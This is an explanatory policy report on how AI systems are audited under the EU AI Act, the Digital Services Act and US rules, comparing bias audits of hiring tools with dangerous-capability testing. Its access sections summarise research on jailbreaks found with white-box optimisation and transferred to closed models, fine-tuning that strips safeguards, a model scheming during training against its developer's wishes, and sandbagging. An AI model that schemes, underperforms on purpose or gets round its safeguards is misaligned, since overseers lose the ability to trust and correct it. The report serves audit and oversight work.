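A tool on the market by the deadline is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launched a résumé ranker in November 2027 could sell the same design to new private employers for years without assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The Commission will therefore have little evidence before 2028 about whether self-assessment detects bias in hiring tools. It needs that evidence before it can sensibly extend outside assessment.

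### How the Act checks a model

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had extra duties since August 2025. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must evaluate each model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

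A systemic risk is a risk, arising from a model's most advanced capabilities, of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so a bias that spread from one model into thousands of products could in principle count as a systemic risk.

The Act leaves the details of evaluation to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, and following it gives a developer no legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether a model poses other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.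 Discrimination isn't one of the four, however, and in practice the model track is mostly about dangerous capabilities.

Signatories must have independent outsiders with relevant expertise evaluate their models, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks. The evaluators must follow strict security rules, and the developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

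A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the Code. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. That is reasonable for a minor update, but models with similar scores may differ in a capability that the benchmarks don't measure. The second is when the developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception could excuse many developers, and those that would prefer not to be evaluated have little reason to search hard. The Code's first draft was firmer. The Decoder reported that it called for sufficient independent testing before deployment, for example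 by the Commission's AI Office and outside evaluators.

*Article 92* of the Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information a developer provides isn't enough to judge the developer's compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It may also demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses.

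The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor has a right to documents but may have no right to examine the model. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary grounds to think the developer broke the law.

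The Commission chooses these experts through an open call, from its scientific panel or through public procurement. The developer can object to an expert but can't select one. The Commission must consider any ties of ownership, management or staff, and any contract with that developer or another AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might struggle to find anyone, because organisations that have tested frontier models usually did so under contract with a developer.

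These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, so the written rules are a better guide to how they will work than experience is. The rules let the AI Office decide whether to evaluate a model, whereas large developers in Illinois will need an audit every year.

### One model, two cut-offs

Suppose a general-purpose model passes all its developer's tests. A software company builds it into a tool that scores résumés, and two employers buy the tool. Each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, with the same mix of résumés. The first employer sets a lenient cut-off because it has many openings, while the second has few and sets a strict one.

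| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Strict | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) | 0.60 |

Under the four-fifths rule, the first employer's ratio would raise no concern, while the second's would warrant an investigation. Yet both employers used the same model, which gave both sets of applicants the same scores.

The ratios differ because small differences between groups affect the ratio more near the top of the scale. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves. If the women's average were slightly lower and the spread were the same, a ratio of 0.90 at the lenient cut-off would become about 0.80 at the strict one. If the women's scores were also about 10 per cent less spread out, fewer women would get very high scores, and the ratio at the strict cut-off would fall to 0.60.

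A model-level audit therefore can't certify that a hiring tool is fair in use, because the auditor doesn't know what cut-off each employer will choose. The auditor could still find some kinds of bias. If the model gave a higher score to "Emily" than to "Lakisha" for the same résumé, every company that built a hiring tool on it would have reason to worry. Even if the scores were equal, the tool's maker could create a gap between groups, for example by instructing the model to mark down career breaks.

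An audit of the tool can also miss the problem, because the Act makes the tool's provider responsible for the assessment, but the employer may choose the cut-off. New York's formula wouldn't help, because the median score it uses is close to the lenient cut-off in this example. The provider could instead calculate the ratio at a range of cut-offs and tell employers which ones it had tested.

### A danger that no application reveals

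Suppose the same model can also break into computer networks. An auditor who tested the résumé tool by feeding it résumés and checking the scores would not discover this. A customer-service chatbot and a translation app built on the model might look equally harmless. But anyone who had direct access to the model or stole its weights could use it to attack a hospital.

A capability can also be divided among applications. One product might search a company's own code for flaws, another might automate routine work on its network, and a third might write marketing emails. Auditors could reasonably approve all three, but none of them would have tested whether the model could combine these skills to write a deceptive email, get into a network and exploit a flaw there. Probably only someone testing the model as a whole would check for that combination.

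Testing only the model can also miss capabilities, because the tester has to guess what other companies will add to it. A company that builds on the model can connect it to the internet, a specialised database or laboratory equipment, which may let it do things it couldn't do alone.

### Auditing in layers

Jakob Mökander and colleagues (2023) made an early case for auditing at several levels in *Auditing large language models*. They proposed audits of the developer's governance, of the model before its release and of the applications that companies build on it, with the results of each audit informing the others. Brundage and colleagues call the mistakes this could prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. They were writing about frontier developers, but an employer would make the same mistake if it relied on a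 model's clean test results to defend its hiring decisions.

Layers also let each company blame another. Suppose women rejected by the second employer bring a complaint. The employer replies that it bought a tool that the maker had declared compliant. The tool's maker blames a model that it can't inspect. The model's developer points out that the tool's maker wrote the instructions and the employer set the cut-off. Each company may be partly right, and the applicants have no way to check.

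The Act deals with part of this problem by making the provider of a high-risk tool responsible for its compliance, even if the provider bought the model from someone else. The provider therefore can't refuse to do the assessment. But this doesn't establish what caused the gap. An auditor who could run the tool might find out by changing the cut-off, then the instructions, then the model, one at a time. In the example, moving from the strict cut-off to the lenient one raises the ratio from 0.60 to 0.90, so the employer's choice of cut-off accounts for most of the gap. The rest could come from the model, the instructions or the résumés.

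Regulators, too, could pass responsibility to one another. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If it builds the tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities supervise most employers in either case. Having one office supervise both the tool and the model should make it easier to trace a fault from one to the other, but many tool makers will buy their models from other companies, so two regulators will have to cooperate.

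### What evidence could pass between layers

A model's developer already has to give the tool's maker some evidence. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists a duty to give documentation to companies that build on a model. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk tool and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

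A stronger duty applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants. The chatbot's provider must then share its documentation and known failures with the company and give it access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It could do this with a sentence in its terms of use, but it would then turn away customers who wanted to use the chatbot for hiring.

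The auditor of a hiring tool would benefit most from the model auditor's results on matched résumés and from a list of the model's known weaknesses. Both would show where to look for bias in the tool, without proving that it was fair, and both would go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A report on one version of a model would then lapse when the developer replaced that version, and the tool's auditor would need to know.

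Audits of applications could also reveal problems in the underlying model. If 20 hiring tools from different makers used the same model, and auditors found that women did slightly worse in all of them, the model would be an obvious place to look for the cause. No single auditor could see this pattern, so somebody, perhaps the AI Office, would have to collect the results in a form that allowed comparison. Reports of serious incidents wouldn't be enough, because a gap that looked acceptable in each tool might never lead to a report. A tool maker that suspects a model's developer of breaking the rules can complain to the Commission, but it would first need some evidence.

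Other information should not be shared. The auditor of a résumé ranker, for example, doesn't need to know how the underlying model might help someone make a pathogen.

The Act also restricts the data that bias auditors most need. It allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to employers and to developers of general-purpose models. But whoever uses the data may not give other parties access to it, and must delete it after correcting the bias. An outside auditor would probably have to accept the provider's calculations for ethnic groups without checking the underlying records. A person's sex isn't in the same protected category under EU law, so the auditor could more easily verify the ratio for women.

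## The EU Digital Services Act: one audit and one data-access rule for many risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already puts discrimination and threats to public security under a single audit. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's summary, lists the "systemic risks" that these companies must assess and reduce, including illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and negative effects on elections, public health and public security. The same duties apply to a platform that shows well-paid jobs mostly to men and to one that criminals use to plan an attack. Legislators had social networks, online shops and search engines in mind, but the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the same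 rules in August 2026.

### The yearly audit

Each company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense, to assess whether it complies with the DSA. The auditor needs expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms, but no public body has to approve it first. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, whereas Illinois entitles auditors of frontier developers only to "materials".

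The Commission's detailed rules for these audits, set out in a delegated regulation, require a "reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

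The company must publish the audit report, its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor. It may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the complete ones. Illinois doesn't guarantee its officials complete versions.

### Auditing without a benchmark

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* draws on an analysis by KPMG, an accounting firm that does some of these audits itself. It reports that 19 of the 21 services with published audits in the second round, in late 2025, received a negative overall opinion, although only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11 per cent a year earlier. The shares of the three types of conclusion add up to 100 per cent, so the figures seem to omit duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Some of the improvement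 may therefore come from auditors not giving opinions.

Auditors were most lenient on the duties that the law defines least clearly. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all 19 first-round audits handled the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them. There was no settled benchmark for an adequate risk assessment, so most auditors checked that the company had a documented process and that its paperwork was in order. A company must also do an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Three auditors, for example, advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when to do this, but none of them said that a particular feature should have been assessed.

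When EY audited Facebook, it mostly copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where the company had them, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). For instance, the law requires "timely" decisions on users' complaints, and Facebook defines "timely" as within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel objects that auditors who work this way check whether a company complies with its own reading of the DSA. Illinois deliberately chose a similar arrangement for frontier developers, but the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law itself.

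The accounting firms also declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the companies' algorithms. Those algorithms determine which jobs, news and advertisements people see, so the audits left out much of what a bias auditor would want to measure. Holznagel found little sign of large-scale testing of any kind. This is partly because the delegated regulation requires tests of algorithms only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, points out that the regulation also recommends no standard definitions, methods or datasets.

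FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X showed that a more demanding audit was possible. FTI tested the readability of X's terms and conditions to decide whether they were clear. It also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had assessed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. But most of its criticisms were about assessments that X hadn't done properly, and FTI didn't measure the risks independently.

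X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed an industry group's guidance that auditors should, in many cases, give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for omitting these conclusions. Omitting them removes the independent check where regulators already suspect a problem.

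Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found on 1 December that many auditors in the third round had again declined to judge matters under investigation. Deloitte declined to judge seven such matters in its audit of the online shop Shein. But some auditors were stricter. FTI, which now audits AliExpress, concluded that the marketplace hadn't shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough. AliExpress had used KPMG in the first round, so changing auditors doesn't always get a company a more lenient one.

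Benchmarks may help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare their procedures with them. FTI rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. That could reflect the new guidelines or FTI's willingness to criticise its clients. The Commission is also setting expectations through enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May over an inadequate risk assessment. But that fine was for underestimating the sale of unsafe toys, so auditors can learn little from it about how to assess discrimination or assistance with cyberattacks.

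### Two ways for researchers to get data

The DSA also lets outside researchers study the risks. Article 40 gives them one route to public data and another to internal data. The Irish regulator's guidance, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025), explains that researchers apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data on its service, such as public posts. They don't need to work for a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and use it to study systemic risks in the EU.

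A national regulator has to vet researchers before they can get internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose who funds the work, and show that they need the data and can protect it. These conditions would probably exclude a commercial auditing firm, whether it specialised in bias or in dangerous capabilities. The Commission's delegated act on data access, in force since late October 2025, set up a central portal for applications and requires companies to describe the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for.

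An applicant first considers whether public data would be enough, then applies through the portal to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. For most of the large companies, that base is in Ireland. The regulator in the applicant's country can give an initial assessment, but the regulator in the company's country decides and, if it approves the application, sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

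Applicants can fail well before that stage. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that asked for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed five of seven criteria. For example, it hadn't proved that it met the conditions for vetted status or said enough about its independence from commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot project on these procedures, so less experienced applicants may struggle too.

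Regulators across the EU had received only 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the subjects included AI features. The Commission didn't report how many applications had succeeded. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note written after the Irish regulator issued guidance in February, reported that the regulator hadn't yet sent any company a data request.

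### The case against X

Enforcement has mostly concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the Commission's reasoning in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For the first five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. It rejected researchers for living outside the EU, and its terms prohibited researchers from collecting public data with their own software, which can expose those who do so to lawsuits.

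The Commission rejected X's narrow view of what counts as research into systemic risks. X had argued that researchers should study how its system worked. The Commission said they could also study how people misused it, and that the research could come from many academic fields. On that reading, studies of biased job advertisements and of criminals recruiting hackers could both qualify.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to data, process their applications faster and stop prohibiting them from collecting public data themselves. X has six months to make the changes, and an outside audit will follow (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit.

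Official data access can also leave out much of the data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) used automated accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed people around two elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49 per cent of the posts because their accounts had too few followers. TikTok's browser version transmitted 186 pieces of information, but its research tool provided only 32. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they had made a post less visible. Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to make the same comparison, not just check that X has an application form and a fee waiver.

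### What ChatGPT's designation opens up

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, and its search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*). OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI follows the same timetable as the first designated companies, its first audit report will appear in the spring of 2028.

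It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" even though the designation rests on search. If the Commission disagrees, researchers could probably study which news sites ChatGPT cites but not how it ranks résumés that an employer pastes in. Companies that build hiring tools on OpenAI's models wouldn't have to give researchers anything under this designation.

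People's conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private, so the public-data route will offer much less than it does on a social network. Researchers will need vetted access to see how people use ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study AI search, investigating whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

### What logs of real use could show

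Suppose regulators decide that the chat function is covered, and OpenAI gives vetted researchers a random sample of a million conversations. If one in 1,000 involves assessing job applicants, the sample will contain about 1,000 such conversations. A researcher could see how employers phrase these requests, then use similar phrasing to test the model with matched résumés. That would make the test more realistic than one based on guesses about what employers ask.

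A second researcher wants to know whether people ask for help with biological weapons. If one conversation in 10 million contains such a request, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. This researcher would need OpenAI to search all its logs, or to hand over the conversations its safety filters had flagged. Both researchers could use the same application process and secure computer system, but they would need different data.

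Logs can reveal misuse that laboratory testers would not anticipate, such as a criminal spreading an attack over dozens of harmless-looking requests. They can't show what an unreleased model can do, because nobody outside the company has used it. They also reveal little about the capabilities of a released model whose filters block dangerous requests. A thief who ran a stolen copy of a model on their own computers would leave no record with the developer. The DSA's data access could therefore supplement dangerous-capability testing but couldn't replace it.

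### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies object that access would expose their users' personal data and their own secrets. X's argument was weak because X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. OpenAI would have a better case, since people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and employers. An employer may also paste in the résumé of an applicant who doesn't know that a researcher could read it. Removing names wouldn't always hide people's identities, and it would remove information that a study of bias might need.

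Under the DSA's main safeguard, the regulator considers the privacy, security and confidentiality risks and then sets the conditions of access. It could require researchers to work in a secure system that prevents them from copying conversations. OpenAI could also run a researcher's analysis itself and release only the totals, though the researcher would then have to trust that the company had used complete records. Trade secrets need similar care, but they don't automatically entitle a company to refuse access.

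Vetted researchers must also promise to publish their results free of charge. That suits a study of discrimination, but a researcher who discovered how people got past ChatGPT's filters could help attackers by publishing the method. Researchers must take users' rights into account when publishing, but the rule doesn't mention this danger, so the regulator and the researcher would have to agree in advance on what to leave out.

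## What each kind of auditor needs to see

EU officials can demand a model's weights, Illinois entitles auditors to documents, and New York City's hiring auditors work with whatever records their clients provide. Whether that access is enough depends on what the auditor wants to establish.

### Forms of access

The simplest form of access, called black-box access, is the ability to send queries to a model, which anyone with a ChatGPT account has. Other forms can involve the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training; its activations, which are the values it computes while processing an input; or fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a small set of examples.

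| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real use | How a tool treated the people it assessed | How it would treat anyone else |
| Queries | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses | How it responds to inputs nobody thought to try |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer | Why it preferred the one it gave |
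| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training brings out an ability or removes a safeguard | Whether anyone will do this in practice |
| Weights and activations | What information the model represents internally, and which inputs make it fail | What its developers knew or intended |
| Training data | Whether the data are skewed, illegal or full of test questions | How the finished model behaves |
| Internal documents | What the company says it tested and decided | Whether the documents are accurate |
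| Interviews with staff | How people make decisions in practice | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" for access to code, data, documents and other information about how a company built and used the model. White-box access doesn't include outside-the-box access, so an auditor could study every weight in a model and never learn that a manager had ignored a failed test.

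### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit, mainly because there are too many possible inputs. A tester has to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a rare prompt that gets round a model's safeguards or triggers behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Testers can therefore prove that a fault exists, but can't rule one out however many queries they run.

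White-box access allows a more systematic search. The tester can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, then keep adjusting the input to bring the model closer to failure. This works very well on image classifiers. It is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish that a human tester would never think to write.

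Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite this as evidence that the strongest methods need white-box access to some model. It also shows that a tester without access to the target's weights can sometimes use attacks developed on another model.

It is also hard to examine the parts of a system separately through queries alone. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter that blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone might steal the model without the filter. Auditors can also fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if it didn't refuse. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed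 a model's safeguards.

Examining activations might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. The auditor could find examples of this by querying the chatbot, but couldn't rule it out that way. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike. But the methods for reading activations are immature, and an auditor could miss information that is there.

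### The argument for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it produces evidence about the actual system. Models made with the same training data or the same training procedure can behave very differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or the procedure can't be sure how the finished model will behave. Queries also require few resources, reveal few secrets, and let an auditor use the same test on different models.

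Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. For example, Facebook's news feed once gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like", which promoted posts that made people angry. An auditor who had seen that weighting early might have made the company justify it. But Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access, since nobody could tailor a widely used audit to the details of every system.

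Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups want auditors to be able to query the system, and both accept that some questions require more access. They differ on how far to trust the answers to those queries. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, because a developer that knows the test can adjust the outputs on test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

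*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) questions the emphasis on access and proposes weighing deeper access against more data and computing power, because either of those also lets an auditor test more thoroughly and reach firmer conclusions. This correction is useful because an auditor who gets a model's weights but only one day of computing time can do only limited testing.

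Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside auditors to see how a model was trained as well as the finished model. Apollo argues in a July 2026 proposal, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, that a model might start scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final version. Auditors would test intermediate versions, examine the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs.

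Apollo has tried the first of these on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. After further fine-tuning by Apollo, a late version sided with the system grading its work over the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time in one scenario, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. This shows that such behaviour can change during training, but it became more common, so the result doesn't confirm the fear that final tests would miss it. Apollo hopes to do these assessments itself.

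### What a bias auditor needs

A bias auditor mainly needs records of what happened to people and which groups they belong to, as New York City's audits show. White-box access to a résumé ranker wouldn't reveal that half the rejected applicants had declined to state their sex.

Querying the tool is useful when records are missing or when the auditor wants to isolate a cause. Cen and Alur point out that creating test data for New York's audit requires at least the ability to query the tool. Submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name would show whether the name affects the score. It would not show whether the tool disadvantages women who apply for a particular job, because the résumés of real men and women differ in other ways too.

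Source code can help an auditor check a company's claim about its process. Pymetrics, a hiring firm, used models to compare how applicants and an employer's successful staff played computer games. It said it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, and discarded models that failed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues tested this claim in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), after the company gave them its source code, documentation and data.

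The researchers called this a cooperative audit. With access to the code, they could check whether the models used race or sex as an input, whether the fairness test worked as described, and whether someone at the company could bypass the test by mistake or on purpose. An outsider who played the games thousands of times might have found a biased model, but couldn't have shown that the company tested every model before release. The researchers concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed.

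The audit didn't establish, however, whether the games identified good employees or how employers' own decisions affected who got hired. Pymetrics also funded the work, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Even so, the audit is good evidence that reading code can help auditors investigate discrimination, because they can check whether a company's safeguard exists even though code is a poor guide to a tool's outcomes.

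### What a capability tester needs

A capability tester needs the filters switched off and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls a "helpful-only" model. The paper adds that reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, can help a tester distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from a real inability.

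Even then, failures are hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice network 100 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 per cent.

That may not be very reassuring. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would fail all 100 attempts in more than a third of such tests, and an attacker who ran it 1,000 times would expect about 10 successes. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row, and to lower it to 0.1 per cent, about 3,000.

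The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester uses the same method throughout, so its result applies only to that method. With a better prompt, a tool for scanning networks or some fine-tuning, the model might succeed half the time. Running the original prompt another 10,000 times would produce a very low limit without revealing this.

The two kinds of audit differ most in what the auditor needs to see. A bias auditor usually wants to know how a tool treats people in ordinary use, so more records of that use make the answer more precise. A capability tester wants to know the most a model can do for a determined attacker, so finding better test methods often helps more than repeating the same tests.

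A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested ways to get full performance from models built to do this. Prompting was unreliable, but training worked consistently, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. A tester who could only send queries would therefore have missed some of what these models could do.

But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less if the auditor wants to know what an attacker could do with stolen weights, rather than whether the model is deceptive, because the attacker could also train the model.

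### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, each with more access, time and checking than the one below. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor does and sees | What could still escape notice | Cost | Feasible |
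|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spends weeks or a few months on one system, with queries, output probabilities, chains of thought and limited documents | Deliberate concealment, or abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Spends months or more on the company, with grey-box access, safety records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or systems the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
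| AAL-3 | Monitors the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with several teams, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model was the one customers were using. AAL-4 is for situations where nobody trusts the company at all, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

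Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice. It goes beyond ordinary black-box access because the auditor can switch off filters. The dates for the top two levels are largely aspirational because they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

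The levels don't suit every audit. An Illinois auditor may read a developer's unredacted documents without testing its model, which meets part of AAL-2 but falls short of AAL-1. A New York hiring auditor who calculates ratios from a client's spreadsheet also takes a lot on trust, but the published summary doesn't have to show how much. A similar scale for bias audits could at least distinguish an auditor who traced the records to their source from one who accepted them as supplied.

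### Objections to deep access

Companies mainly object that access creates opportunities for theft. Weights are expensive to produce, easy to copy and dangerous if misused. Cen and Alur suggest that the training procedure may be an even more valuable secret, because it describes how to build the product. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

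Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine weights without taking a copy. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's analyses there, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access. Some analyses would still reveal enough information for someone to reconstruct the weights, so the developer would need a way to object to particular requests, and someone would have to settle the disputes.

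Auditors can also work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting how long evaluators have access and how many queries they can send. OpenAI limited the number of queries when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini.

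Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit those employees. This is a fair point about motive, but auditors would still add to the number of people with access. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt that developers could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality rules as firmly as their own staff without legal support.

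Companies can also use trade secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. To discourage unjustified secrecy, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. The rule would work just as well for a hiring vendor that withheld its scores.

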